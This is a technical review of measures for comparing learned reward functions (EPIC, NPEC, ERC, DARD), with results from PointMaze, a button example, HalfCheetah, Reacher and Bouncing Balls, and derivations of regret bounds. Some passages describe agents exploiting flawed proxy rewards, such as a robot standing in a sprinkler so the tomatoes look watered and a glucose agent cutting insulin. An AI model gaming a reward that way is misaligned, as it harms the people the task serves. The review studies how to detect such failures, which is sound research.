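The choice of data matters most for Mirage. On expert data, its EPIC distance from the ground truth is 0.05 thousandths, the same as the distance measured between the ground truth and itself. On random data it is 17.0 thousandths, about half that of Regress, the best of the learned reward functions. On mixed data it is 397 thousandths. An agent trained on Mirage gets a return of −30.4 in the training maze, compared with −5.47 for an agent trained on Regress. Anyone who used random or expert data to pick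 the closest of the five candidates would therefore have picked one of the worst.

The result on random data is also unstable. Its 95% interval reaches 35.2, more than twice the mean, although each measurement uses 32,768 transitions. A few visits to the mirage probably account for most of the distance, and their number varies between samples. Button d had the same effect in the expert's data, where a single extra press changed the distance noticeably.

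The mixed rollouts reveal Mirage's difference in reward because they reach places that neither policy reaches alone. The expert steers the point around the wall, then the random policy takes over and the point wanders away from the goal. For Mirage, the average squared gap between the standardised rewards (4D²) rises from about 0.001 on random data to 0.63 on mixed data.

Alternating the two policies within a run matters in PointMaze because pooling the random and expert data, as the equal mixture in the button example did, would not have helped. A pool contains only transitions that were already in at least one of the sources. Mirage's errors would have stayed just as rare, and its distance should have stayed about as small as on random data alone.

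Making the expert less strict can also widen the coverage of expert data. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) measured EPIC distances in a small grid world on two coverage distributions. One weighted every feasible transition equally. The other came from a softened expert, which usually prefers better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, and was chosen for its slightly greater coverage. The EPIC distances of reward functions learned from preferences began to rise after 400,000 training steps, so more training seemed to make them worse. In a grid, a distribution that includes every feasible transition can't miss a mirage completely. It is impossible to list every transition in a continuous maze, and a softened expert helps only if its mistakes take it far enough from its usual route.

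Gleave and colleagues point out that any black-box test of a reward function, including training an agent on it, can only detect errors on the transitions it visits. But training an agent, unlike evaluating on a fixed sample of transitions, involves a search for high reward. That search exposed the error in Mirage because Mirage's reward is highest where it is wrong.

### Two sources of data can agree and both be wrong

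Kendall's tau is a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. One goes through every pair of candidates and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D). Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they agree on exactly half of the pairs.

On random data, EPIC orders the five candidates Mirage, Regress, Pref, AIRL SO, AIRL SA. Expert data give the same order, so tau between random and expert data is 1.0. On mixed data, the order is Regress, Pref, Mirage, AIRL SO, AIRL SA. Mirage now comes after Regress and Pref, so two of the ten pairs are reversed and eight keep their order. Tau between random and mixed data is therefore (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

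Tau would be a misleading guide to which data to trust here. The random and expert data give identical rankings, but both put Mirage first. The mixed data give a different ranking and are the only data that do not put Mirage first. Agreement between two datasets supports a ranking only to the extent that one dataset would have revealed mistakes in the other's ranking. The random and expert data both had almost no transitions near the mirage, so neither could reveal the other's mistake.

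The tau of 0.6 is slightly uncertain because Mirage's distance on mixed data is 397, with an interval from 381 to 414, which includes AIRL SO's distance of 404. If the two swapped ranks, tau would be 0.4.

The same calculation for the baselines gives a less flattering picture of EPIC.

| Data compared | EPIC | ERC | NPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and expert | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Random and mixed | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
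| Expert and mixed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

EPIC and ERC have the same three values in a different arrangement, so neither has the more stable order once Mirage is included. ERC does better on random data, where it puts Mirage third, behind Regress and Pref. This may be because a run that ends near the mirage collects a lot of extra reward, so its return stands out from the others. But the margin is small (35.3 against 24.9 for Pref), and Mirage's distance would still pass most thresholds. On expert data, ERC also puts Mirage first.

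### Deliberately bad data

Gleave and colleagues also tried four poor coverage distributions. For the shuffled data, they randomly recombined the states, actions and next states from random rollouts, which produces jumps across the maze that no agent could make. For the independent data, they drew each component of the states from a normal distribution, without using rollouts. For the Jail data, a random agent stays inside a square 0.09 wide, and the goal is 0.5 away. For the wrong-corner data, a policy heads for the corner opposite the goal.

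| Reward function | Shuffled | Independent | Jail | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regress | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Pref | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| AIRL SO | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
| AIRL SA | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |
| Mirage | 42.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Going by the means in the paper's table, EPIC's ranking changes in two of the four distributions, although only one change is described in the text. In Jail, the learned reward functions rank Pref, AIRL SA, Regress, AIRL SO, which agrees with the usual order on only three of the six pairs, so tau is 0. With the wrong-corner data, AIRL SA moves ahead of AIRL SO, and tau is 0.67. Sampling error does not explain that swap, because the 95% intervals for both distances are no wider than about one unit.

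The swap in the wrong corner is harmless in practice, since both AIRL rewards produce bad agents. The change in Jail is more serious. Ranking Pref first is fine, but someone using the Jail results to choose between Regress and AIRL SA would pick AIRL SA, whose agent returns −30.7.

Range restriction probably explains much of the Jail results, because the true reward can't vary much inside such a small square. Jail is the narrowest of these distributions, and Regress's distance from the ground truth is largest there, so narrow coverage does not make Regress look more similar to the ground truth.

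NPEC's order changes in the same two distributions as EPIC's. ERC needs complete runs, so it applies only to Jail and the wrong corner, and its order changes in both. By the number of distributions affected, EPIC has no advantage over NPEC, but its order changes less. In Jail, NPEC and ERC both put Regress last, with a tau of −0.33 against the usual order.

Mirage has the smallest EPIC distance in all four distributions. Counting the random and expert rollouts, it ranks first on six of the seven data sources, so a majority vote across them would have chosen it.

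Another problem with the shuffled and independent data is that they include transitions that cannot happen, and a learned reward function may assign these arbitrary rewards. DARD, a later measure from Wulfe and colleagues, is designed to avoid such transitions. In PointMaze the shuffled data did little harm. Regress and Pref are farther from the ground truth than on the ordinary rollouts, but still much closer to it than the AIRL rewards, and the reward functions rank in the usual order.

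### Did the candidates see the test data in training?

The distances for Regress and Pref may be stable partly because of their training data, which came in fresh batches from the coverage distribution. For PointMaze, the paper lists all three kinds of rollouts as coverage distributions but does not specify which of them were used for the batches. Because the batches were fresh, the models did not simply memorise the test transitions. However, at least one kind of evaluation data came from the same distribution as the training data.

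The distances are not enough to determine which rollouts Regress and Pref were trained on. Both are closest to the ground truth on mixed data, but so is AIRL SO, which was trained only on expert demonstrations. All three are more likely closest on mixed data because the mixed rollouts contain a wider range of true rewards, which lowers the distance for many candidates.

The AIRL rewards also did not clearly benefit from familiar data. AIRL SA has its largest distance on expert data, the kind it trained on. This can happen because AIRL does not train on the true rewards of the demonstrations, and many different reward functions can distinguish the expert from another agent equally well.

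The deliberately bad data give some idea of how Regress behaves away from its training data. Its distance is between 26 and 36 on the three ordinary kinds of rollouts, but rises to 128 on shuffled data, 206 in the wrong corner, 398 on independent data and 705 in Jail. Standardisation accounts for some of the increase, especially in Jail, so bad extrapolation does not explain all of it. Training Regress separately on random, expert and mixed rollouts, then measuring each version on all three, would separate the two effects.

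## What a small distance guarantees about the trained agent

A small distance between a candidate and the true reward implies that an agent trained on the candidate will do well, but only if the evaluation data cover the places where the trained agent will go. Gleave et al. and Laidlaw et al. have each proved a theorem that quantifies this condition, and experiments with retrained agents show what can happen when it isn't met.

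### EPIC's regret bound

For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues proved that

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ).

D is the EPIC distance between the true reward R and the candidate reward, and ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of R on the data. The factor 1 / (1 − γ) is the sum of the discount weights over an endless run, so multiplying by it converts an error per step into an error in the return.

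The coverage constant K depends on two policies, the best one for the true reward and the best one for the candidate. It is the smallest number such that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition more than K times as often as that transition occurs in the coverage distribution. If either policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution lacks, no K is large enough and the theorem does not apply.

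The argument takes four steps.

1. The EPIC distance is half the root-mean-square gap between the two standardised rewards. A mean absolute gap is never larger than a root-mean-square gap, so the mean absolute gap on the data is at most 2D.
2. At each time step, a policy makes every transition at most K times as often as the data contain it. The average gap on the policy's own transitions is therefore at most 2KD, and its returns under the two standardised rewards differ by at most 2KD / (1 − γ).
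3. The candidate rates its own best policy at least as highly as the truly best one. The true reward can disagree only as far as the two rewards differ on the returns of these two policies. That allows one error of 2KD / (1 − γ) per policy, or 4KD / (1 − γ) in total.
4. Undoing the standardisation multiplies this by the size of the canonical true reward. The canonical reward is a sum of four terms, none of them larger than ‖R‖, so its size is at most 4‖R‖, which brings the factor to 16.

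The environment's dynamics affect the guarantee only through K. The same measured distance therefore gives a guarantee for untested environments too, provided the data also cover what the best policies would do there. Training an agent on the candidate reward function can't give such a guarantee.

### The bound for candidate Z

In the button example, candidate Z rates the worst button, d, highest, so the best policy for Z always presses d, while the best policy for the true reward always presses a. K is therefore the larger of 1 divided by a's weight in the data and 1 divided by d's weight. On random data both values are 4, so K is 4. On expert data the value is 1.4 for a and 100 for d, so K is 100. On the equal mixture, d has the larger value, and K is about 7.7.

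The factor 1 / (1 − γ) drops out when regret is counted per press, which leaves these bounds for Z.

| Data | K | ‖R‖ | Distance | Bound on regret per press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 1.87 | 0.775 | 93 |
| Expert | 100 | 2.73 | 0.378 | 1,649 |
| Equal mixture | 7.7 | 2.34 | 0.694 | 200 |

No agent can lose more than 3 per press here, so all three bounds are correct but add no information. Comparing them still shows that a smaller distance can come with a weaker guarantee. Going from random to expert data halves Z's distance but multiplies K by 25, so Z's bound is by far the largest on the expert data, where its distance is smallest.

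For the bound to fall below 3, a candidate whose agent presses d would need a distance below 0.025 on random data, 0.010 on the mixture or 0.0007 on expert data. The best learned reward function in PointMaze had a distance of 0.026.

Part of the slack comes from the fourth step of the proof. With a single state, the size of the canonical reward is the standard deviation of the true reward. On expert data this is 0.55, while 4‖R‖ is 10.9. Using the standard deviation instead of 4‖R‖ cuts the expert bound from 1,649 to 83 and the random bound from 93 to 14. Most of the remaining slack comes from K, because the proof has to allow for all the disagreement being on the transitions that the data undercount most.

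Calculating K also requires knowing what the best policies do. Gleave and colleagues point out that computing these policies is often infeasible, and if it were easy there would be little need for a distance. Someone who does not know which button a candidate favours has to assume it is the one that is rarest in the data. This assumption leaves K unchanged for Z, but for Y, whose agent correctly presses a, it raises K on the expert data from 1.4 to 100.

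Requiring the condition at every time step also makes K larger, even when the data match the policy perfectly. Suppose an expert always completes an errand in the same ten steps, and the data are the expert's own rollouts. Each transition makes up a tenth of the data, but the expert makes the fifth transition with probability 1 at the fifth step. This is ten times the transition's share of the data, so K is 10.

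### How close can a bad candidate get?

With only four buttons, we can calculate exactly how small the distance can be when the candidate's agent presses the wrong button. Suppose the agent presses d and the distance is measured on the expert data. The closest candidate that produces this agent matches the true reward for b and c, and gives a and d the same value, which is the average of their true rewards weighted by the data. Raising the value of d slightly then makes the agent press it. On random data, a, b and d must all have the same value, because otherwise the agent would press b. The other cases work the same way.

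| Agent presses | Regret | Smallest distance, random data | Expert data | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 0.160 | 0.459 | 0.199 |
| c | 2 | 0.336 | 0.184 | 0.319 |
| d | 3 | 0.609 | 0.283 | 0.538 |

On random data and on the mixture, a larger regret requires a larger distance. A distance below 0.336 on random data rules out a regret of 2 or more, and a distance below 0.160 rules out any regret. The theorem's limits are much lower. On random data, only a candidate at least 0.609 away can produce an agent that presses d, but the theorem rules out such an agent only below 0.025.

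On expert data, the pattern does not hold. A candidate that makes its agent lose 2 per press can have a distance as small as 0.184, while one that makes its agent lose only 1 has a distance of at least 0.459. Y, which causes no loss, has a distance of 0.207, so a harmful candidate can have a smaller distance than Y.

The limits also shrink as the expert presses the rare buttons less often. If the expert pressed c and d only once each in 10,000 presses, and pressed b more often to make up the difference, a candidate at a distance of only 0.033 could make its agent press d. Every dataset that contains all four buttons has some distance below which regret is zero, but no single distance is safe on all datasets. This is a reason to distrust any fixed threshold given without a description of the data.

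### Broad data, but not too broad

These results favour broad data, since K is large whenever a policy relies on transitions that are rare in the data. However, weight on impossible transitions is wasted because it leaves less for possible ones.

The three-by-three grid in Gleave and colleagues' first example has nine states and five actions (four directions and staying put), so there are 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 triples of state, action and next state. If every triple has equal weight, K can be as high as 405. But if every move succeeds, each action in each state leads to only one next state, so only 45 triples can occur. Spreading the weight evenly over those 45 lowers the limit on K, and with it the regret bound, by a factor of nine.

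The narrower choice is safe only while every move succeeds. On the slippery version of the grid, an agent that tries to go right may end up somewhere else. The 45-triple data contain no slips, so no finite K exists and the guarantee no longer holds. Gleave and colleagues sensibly recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but this requires judging which transitions are plausible in environments the agent has not yet encountered.

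In continuous tasks, there is usually no finite K. For example, a policy may follow a single path through a maze, but a smooth distribution over the whole maze gives any single path a probability of zero. Arbitrary changes to the reward on that path could then change the regret without affecting the distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that rewards cannot change faster than some rate L between neighbouring transitions. Their bound for this case has an extra term that grows with L and with how far probability must be moved to turn the coverage distribution into the policy's distribution of transitions.

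That extra term does not shrink when the EPIC distance shrinks. Gleave and colleagues prove separately that regret still goes to zero as the distance does, as long as the coverage distribution has at least some minimum density everywhere. L could be very large for a neural network, and it is large for a reward function with a narrow false peak like Mirage's. The continuous bound therefore seems more useful as a reason to want smooth reward functions than as a way to calculate a limit on regret.

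A large distance, however, doesn't imply a large regret. Gleave and colleagues explain why no distance between reward functions could guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. If the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same, so regret is zero for any pair of reward functions.

### From correlation to true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues compare the trained agent with the base policy that supplied the data, instead of with the best possible policy. Their theorem also covers any policy, while the EPIC bound covers only the best policies for the two rewards. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the base policy's data. Then

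true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Both gains are increases in average discounted reward per step over the base policy, each in units of that reward's standard deviation on the base policy's data. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the base policy's. For each pair of state and action, take the share of discounted time that the new policy spends on it (μ) and the share that the base policy spends on it (β). Then

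χ² = Σ (μ − β)² / β,

which is zero if the two policies spend their time identically.

The theorem can be derived by standardising both rewards on the base policy's data and writing the proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder. On these data, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². A new policy's proxy gain is then r times its true gain plus the change in the remainder's average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − r²) χ²) to the proxy gain. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward, and dividing the excess by r gives the minimum true gain.

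The theorem requires that r is positive and that the base policy at least occasionally does everything the new policy does, which is equivalent to K being finite. χ² and K are closely related, since χ² + 1 is the average of the ratio μ/β over the new policy's own behaviour, while K is a worst case of a similar ratio.

EPIC canonicalises rewards before correlating them, but Laidlaw and colleagues correlate the raw rewards. Potential shaping can therefore lower r and weaken the guarantee, even though it doesn't change any policy's true gain.

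### The chi-squared bound applied to Z

With the expert as the base policy, Z has a correlation of 0.714 with the true reward. An agent that always presses d spends all its time on a button that the expert presses 1% of the time, so χ² = 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. Its reward under Z rises from 2.71 to 4 per press, a gain of 2.60 standard deviations. The amount to subtract is √(0.490 × 99) = 6.97. The theorem therefore guarantees a true gain of at least

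(2.60 − 6.97) / 0.714 = −6.1

standard deviations, or a loss of no more than 3.35 per press compared with the expert. The actual loss is 2.67. The EPIC bound for the same candidate and the same data was 1,649, so the chi-squared bound is far closer to the truth. Using the standard deviation of the true reward instead of 4‖R‖ accounts for a factor of about 20 of the difference. Another factor of about 10 comes from the rarity of d, which enters under a square root, as about 10 instead of 100.

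The bound can also guarantee that a policy improves on the expert. Under Z, always pressing a gains 0.58 standard deviations over the expert, and its χ² is only 0.43, so the amount to subtract is 0.46. That leaves a guaranteed true gain of 0.18 standard deviations (the actual gain is 0.60). Someone who knew only Z's rewards, the correlation and the expert's habits could therefore tell that always pressing a is an improvement, even though d has a higher reward under Z.

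Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a training method. The agent maximises the proxy minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). For Z, λ is 0.35. The best policy under this penalty presses a 97% of the time and d 3% of the time, and it earns 2.90 per press. The expert earns 2.67, and the agent without a penalty earns nothing. The penalised agent still presses d three times as often as the expert, so the penalty limits the damage from Z's mistake without removing it.

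The choice of base policy matters as much here as the choice of coverage distribution does for EPIC. On random data, Z's correlation is −0.2, so the theorem does not apply. On the equal mixture, the correlation is 0.036. Pressing d then departs less from the base policy, with a χ² of 6.7, but dividing by such a small correlation still leaves a possible loss of 27 standard deviations. Broadening the data reduced χ² but also revealed Z's mistake, and the second effect was stronger here.

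The factor 1/r makes it look as if a worse proxy could guarantee a larger gain. Laidlaw and colleagues show that it cannot, because the guaranteed gain is never more than

√χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²)) / r.

The multiplier of √χ² is 0.10 when the correlation is 0.2, 0.42 when it is 0.714, as it is for Z, and 0.72 when it is 0.95. A weakly correlated proxy can therefore guarantee only a small improvement unless the policy moves far from the base policy, and such large moves are the usual reason the correlation breaks down.

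For any r strictly between 0 and 1, they also construct a task in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. The theorem is therefore more useful for avoiding a loss than for guaranteeing a gain.

### Does the penalty work in practice?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. A neural network estimates χ² during training by learning to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's.

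The table shows the median true reward over five runs. The usual penalty, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the two policies' action probabilities in the same state. The χ² penalty compares how often the policies visit each state-action pair.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
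| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all four tasks, the proxy correlated with the true reward on the base policy's data, but optimising it without a penalty produced a much worse agent than the base policy. The χ² penalty prevented this in every task. With the penalty, the agent achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward gave in the glucose task, but only about a tenth of it in the pandemic task.

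The glucose task also shows why comparing actions is not enough. The proxy there counts the cost of insulin, so the agent learns to give slightly less each time. In any single state, its choices are close to the base policy's, but the small differences add up, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to give a general guarantee like theirs. So an agent whose individual decisions resemble the evaluation data can still reach states that the data do not contain.

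These results somewhat overstate what a designer could achieve, because the table reports each method at its best penalty strength, and choosing that strength requires the true reward. The strength given by the theorem also depends on r, which a designer who has only the proxy would have to estimate. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on states and actions worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions alone, which makes a rough estimate less risky.

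### Good agents from bad reward functions

A trained agent's success is weaker evidence about its reward function than it seems. AIRL, which produced two of the learned reward functions in PointMaze, trains an agent, called the generator, at the same time as the reward function. In the training maze, the two generators got returns of −5.43 (AIRL SO) and −5.05 (AIRL SA), about as good as the −5.19 of an agent trained on the true reward. Agents trained from scratch on the finished reward functions got −27.3 and −30.7.

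Someone who judged the reward functions by their generators would have accepted both. Their EPIC distances from the ground truth were between 0.40 and 0.93 on the three ordinary kinds of rollouts, which correctly indicated a problem. Gleave and colleagues trained each version of AIRL five times and kept the run with the highest true return. If that was the generator's return, they were selecting for the quality of the generator rather than the quality of the reward function.

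Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generator makes, but fail on those of an agent that starts from scratch. This is plausible for AIRL SO but fits AIRL SA less well. AIRL SA's distance of 0.93 on expert rollouts corresponds to a correlation of −0.73 between the canonical rewards, and a generator that returns −5.05 presumably behaves much like the expert. Another possible explanation is that the generator learned from a long series of changing reward functions, so the final one never had to be enough to train an agent by itself. It only had to keep a nearly trained agent from getting worse.

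Both theorems concern the policy that training ends with. But an untrained agent behaves almost at random, and the reward function also has to lead it from there to the goal. If the reward function is accurate near the goal but misleading elsewhere, the agent may get stuck before it reaches the region where the reward is accurate.

The distance was a better guide than the generators throughout training. Gleave and colleagues saved copies of each reward function as it was being trained, measured each copy's EPIC distance on mixed rollouts, and trained a new agent on each copy. Distance and regret tracked each other closely. Both fell quickly for Regress and Pref, and more slowly and unevenly for the AIRL rewards. But the researchers followed only one training run for each reward function, so the result is weak evidence of how closely distance and regret would track each other across repeated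 runs.

### Retraining on a frozen reward function

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* examines the same gap for reward functions learned from preferences. The experimenters repeatedly train an agent on the current reward function, collect short stretches of its behaviour and refit the reward function to comparisons between pairs of these stretches. A program makes the comparisons using the true reward, with some random errors. Finally, the experimenters freeze the reward function, train new agents on it from random starting points and measure their true return.

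One set of experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Every run used 2,000 comparisons between 50-step stretches of behaviour. The experimenters varied only how long the original agent trained, up to 8 million steps, and therefore how skilled it was when it produced the behaviour to be compared. At each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each.

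More training made the original agents better but the new agents worse, probably because of the comparison data. After 8 million steps of training, nearly all the compared behaviour earned a high true reward, while after 1 million steps it was spread across good and bad behaviour. The experimenters hypothesise that the reward function overfits to high-reward behaviour and learns too little about how to get there from poor behaviour, which is where a new agent starts.

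If they are right, evaluation data from the well-trained agent would miss the same behavior that the comparison data misses. Distances measured on that agent's late rollouts could then be small for reward functions that fail to train other agents. Distances measured on rollouts from several stages of training should be more informative.

The HalfCheetah experiment doesn't show whether the reward functions were wrong or merely hard to learn from. A second experiment resolves this by calculating the new agents' nearly optimal policies directly instead of training them. The environment is a 20-by-20 grid, divided into an inside half and an outside half by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying inside, so the original agents spent little time outside and the data barely constrained the reward there.

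With a single neural network as the reward function, some new agents did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The networks had wrongly predicted high rewards in parts of the outside half. Whenever one of these false rewards exceeded the real ones inside, the new agent pursued it. K is large in these cases because the new agent spends its time where there are almost no data.

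When the rewards from five networks were averaged, each network fitted to a resampled version of the data, all the new agents in this grid did at least as well as the original ones. The networks' errors differ from place to place, so averaging lowers the false peaks in reward. The original agents performed about the same with one network as with five, so testing only those agents would have shown no benefit from averaging.

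The study measured its EPIC distances in a simpler 10 by 10 grid, where the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching one corner. The distances began to rise after 400,000 steps of training, but the new agents did not get noticeably worse. With a single goal cell, a reward function can become less accurate across much of the grid and still lead every agent to the right corner. In HalfCheetah, training the original agent for longer did harm the new agents. A rising distance is therefore a reason to retrain an agent and check, but it doesn't prove that the reward function has got worse in a way that matters.

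## Bouncing Balls and Reacher: learned rewards scored on impossible transitions

To remove shaping, EPIC averages rewards over transitions that combine each state with independently drawn actions and next states. Most of these transitions are impossible for any agent to make, so whichever evaluation data one chooses, EPIC evaluates a learned reward function far from its training data, where it is unreliable.

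*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, by Wulfe and colleagues, gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Nothing similar occurs in the robot's training data, so the learned reward for this move is likely to be arbitrary.

Impossible transitions are mainly a problem for learned reward functions, because a hand-written formula usually gives a sensible reward even for an impossible transition. Wulfe and colleagues designed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) for learned reward functions. It needs a transition model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. The model can be a simulator or a network trained on recorded transitions.

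### How DARD removes shaping

DARD keeps EPIC's Pearson distance but changes the canonicalisation. The transformed reward of a recorded transition is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S'')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γE[R(S', A, S'')].

A is a random action, S' is a state the transition model predicts from s, and S'' is a state it predicts from s'. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R changes the four terms as follows.

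| Term | Change |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γR(s', A, S'') | γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(s') |
| −R(s, A, S') | Φ(s) − γΦ(S') |
| −γR(S', A, S'') | γΦ(S') − γ²Φ(S'') |

On average the changes add up to zero, so the shaping disappears. This works for any transition model, even a bad one.

The last term is still slightly out-of-distribution because it uses the reward for moving from S' to S''. The model predicted S'' from s', so the move from S' may be impossible. Suppose a robot on a line of 101 places can step left, step right or stay, and the recorded transition takes it from place 50 to 51. S' is then 49, 50 or 51, and S'' is 50, 51 or 52. Of the nine combinations, only the three that start from 51 are possible, because the other six put the robot one or two places away from where its action would have taken it. EPIC's combinations are off by about 25 places on average, and only about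 one in a hundred is possible.

Predicting the last state from S' would make every move possible, but that state's potential would no longer cancel the potential of S'' in the second term, so some shaping would remain.

Wulfe and colleagues take the actions from an evenly spaced grid because an agent in training may try any of them. The frequency of states and actions in the data therefore does not affect DARD's averages, though it does affect those in the usual version of EPIC. The evaluation data still determine which transitions DARD compares, and its invented transitions stay close to those. Both methods also assume that one can query the reward function at will. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with samples that lack the transitions needed for these averages, a problem it shows for both EPIC and DARD.

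### Two tasks and five runs

Bouncing Balls is a simplified version of driving in traffic. An agent steers towards a goal, which moves each time the agent reaches it, while other balls move around at random. In Reacher, a robot arm has to bring its tip to a target. In both tasks, Wulfe and colleagues measured distances on rollouts of a random policy and of an expert. They also trained an agent on each candidate reward and measured the return it got.

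Three candidates are neural networks. Regress and Pref learn from the same kinds of data as in PointMaze. Regress OOD (for "out-of-distribution") is like Regress, but its training data combine each state with random actions and next states, as EPIC does. Both Regress models learn a shaped version of the true reward, so they will score badly under a distance that fails to remove shaping.

Wulfe and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times, including data collection and reward learning, so their standard errors include the variation from retraining that the PointMaze intervals omit. They used each policy to collect its own training, validation and evaluation sets, so differences between the results on random and expert data may partly come from training the rewards on different data.

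The set-up favours DARD somewhat. In Bouncing Balls, the networks receive the squared change in the other balls' positions as an input, which is tiny for real moves and huge when the balls teleport. Wulfe and colleagues chose such inputs to make the networks vulnerable to impossible transitions. In Reacher, they added a reward for reaching the target and lengthened the time between states so that neighbouring transitions would differ more in reward.

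### Stable distances in the wrong order

These are the Reacher results for the learned reward functions, with distances from the ground truth in thousandths and one standard error after each value.

| Reward function | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | DARD, random | DARD, expert | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regress OOD | 27.3 ± 1.7 | 60.8 ± 4.7 | 30.9 ± 1.4 | 130 ± 16 | 80.4 ± 0.9 |
| Regress | 182 ± 11 | 175 ± 5 | 49.7 ± 2.1 | 184 ± 12 | 82.3 ± 1.3 |
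| Pref | 165 ± 4 | 170 ± 6 | 63.5 ± 2.0 | 251 ± 15 | 32.8 ± 5.0 |

An agent trained on the true reward earns 82.4. Regress produces an equally good agent and Pref a much worse one, but Pref has a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than Regress does on both kinds of data, while Regress has the smaller DARD distance on both.

DARD's values for Regress and Pref grow about fourfold between random and expert data, while EPIC's change by less than 4%. DARD still orders the candidates correctly on both kinds of data, so here it is the better guide to which one to choose, despite its greater value sensitivity.

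The standard errors weaken the case against EPIC a little. Its gap between Regress and Pref is 17 on random data, with a standard error of about 11, and 5 on expert data, with a standard error of about 8, if the estimates are independent. EPIC fails to separate a good reward function from a bad one, but these results don't establish that it reliably reverses them. DARD's gaps are 4.8 and 3.6 times their standard errors, but the comparison rests on a single pair of reward functions.

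EPIC's stability may come from the impossible transitions. For Regress and Pref, errors on these transitions probably make up most of the distance and hide the effect of the data. For Regress OOD, which has learned sensible values for them, EPIC's distance more than doubles between random and expert data.

DARD's growth does matter to someone who wants a fixed threshold, because no single threshold can both accept Regress on expert data and reject Pref on random data. The first requires a threshold above 184, and the second requires one below 63.5.

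### Testing the cause with shuffled training data

Bouncing Balls gives the clearest evidence that impossible transitions cause EPIC's problem. The last two columns of this table give the Pearson distance without canonicalisation.

| Reward function | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | DARD, random | DARD, expert | Pearson, random | Pearson, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regress OOD | 14.4 | 6.20 | 12.3 | 9.63 | 642 | 602 |
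| Regress | 690 | 613 | 28.4 | 12.7 | 642 | 602 |
| Pref | 697 | 650 | 110 | 60.0 | 668 | 639 |
| Feasibility | 642 | 601 | 0 | 0 | 642 | 602 |

Agents trained on Regress and Regress OOD earn almost the same, 12.0 and 11.9. But on random data, EPIC gives Regress OOD a distance of 14.4 and Regress a distance of 690, close to 707, the value for no linear relation. The two models differ mainly in whether they saw shuffled transitions in training. On the same data, EPIC does give Regress a smaller distance than Pref, whose agent earns 10.8, but only by 1%.

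Feasibility shows how the error arises. Wulfe and colleagues wrote it by hand to equal the shaped true reward on possible transitions and return random noise on impossible ones. Almost all the transitions EPIC averages over are impossible, so the noise averages to about zero and the averages can't cancel the shaping. This would explain why Feasibility's EPIC distances are almost identical to its plain Pearson distances.

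The test may be confounded because Regress OOD may also have trained on more labelled examples than Regress. The settings list ten random pairings for Regress OOD in Bouncing Balls and five in Reacher. But another experiment supports the same explanation. Wulfe and colleagues drew 100 datasets at each of several sizes and measured how much the distances varied. EPIC distances varied more than DARD distances for Regress and less for Regress OOD, as expected if the problem is a mismatch between training data and queries.

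Shuffled training is useful for diagnosis but rarely a practical remedy. A program can compute the true reward for a teleporting ball, but a person would probably struggle to assign one.

DARD also places Regress OOD closer to the true reward than Regress in both tasks, although agents trained on the two rewards perform about equally well. Wulfe and colleagues attribute the gap in Reacher to DARD itself querying the rewards on slightly out-of-distribution transitions. On random data in Reacher, the DARD distance is 30.9 for Regress OOD and 49.7 for Regress. The gap is much larger under EPIC, where the distances are 27.3 and 182.

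### Random reward functions in Reacher

To test DARD on a wider range of candidates, Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 reward functions for Reacher by randomly weighting three components: distance from the target, size of the action and reaching the target. Small DARD distances, whether computed on random or expert data, generally went with high returns. The clearest split was between candidates that rewarded reaching the target and those that penalised it, because agents trained to avoid the penalty learned to stay away from the target.

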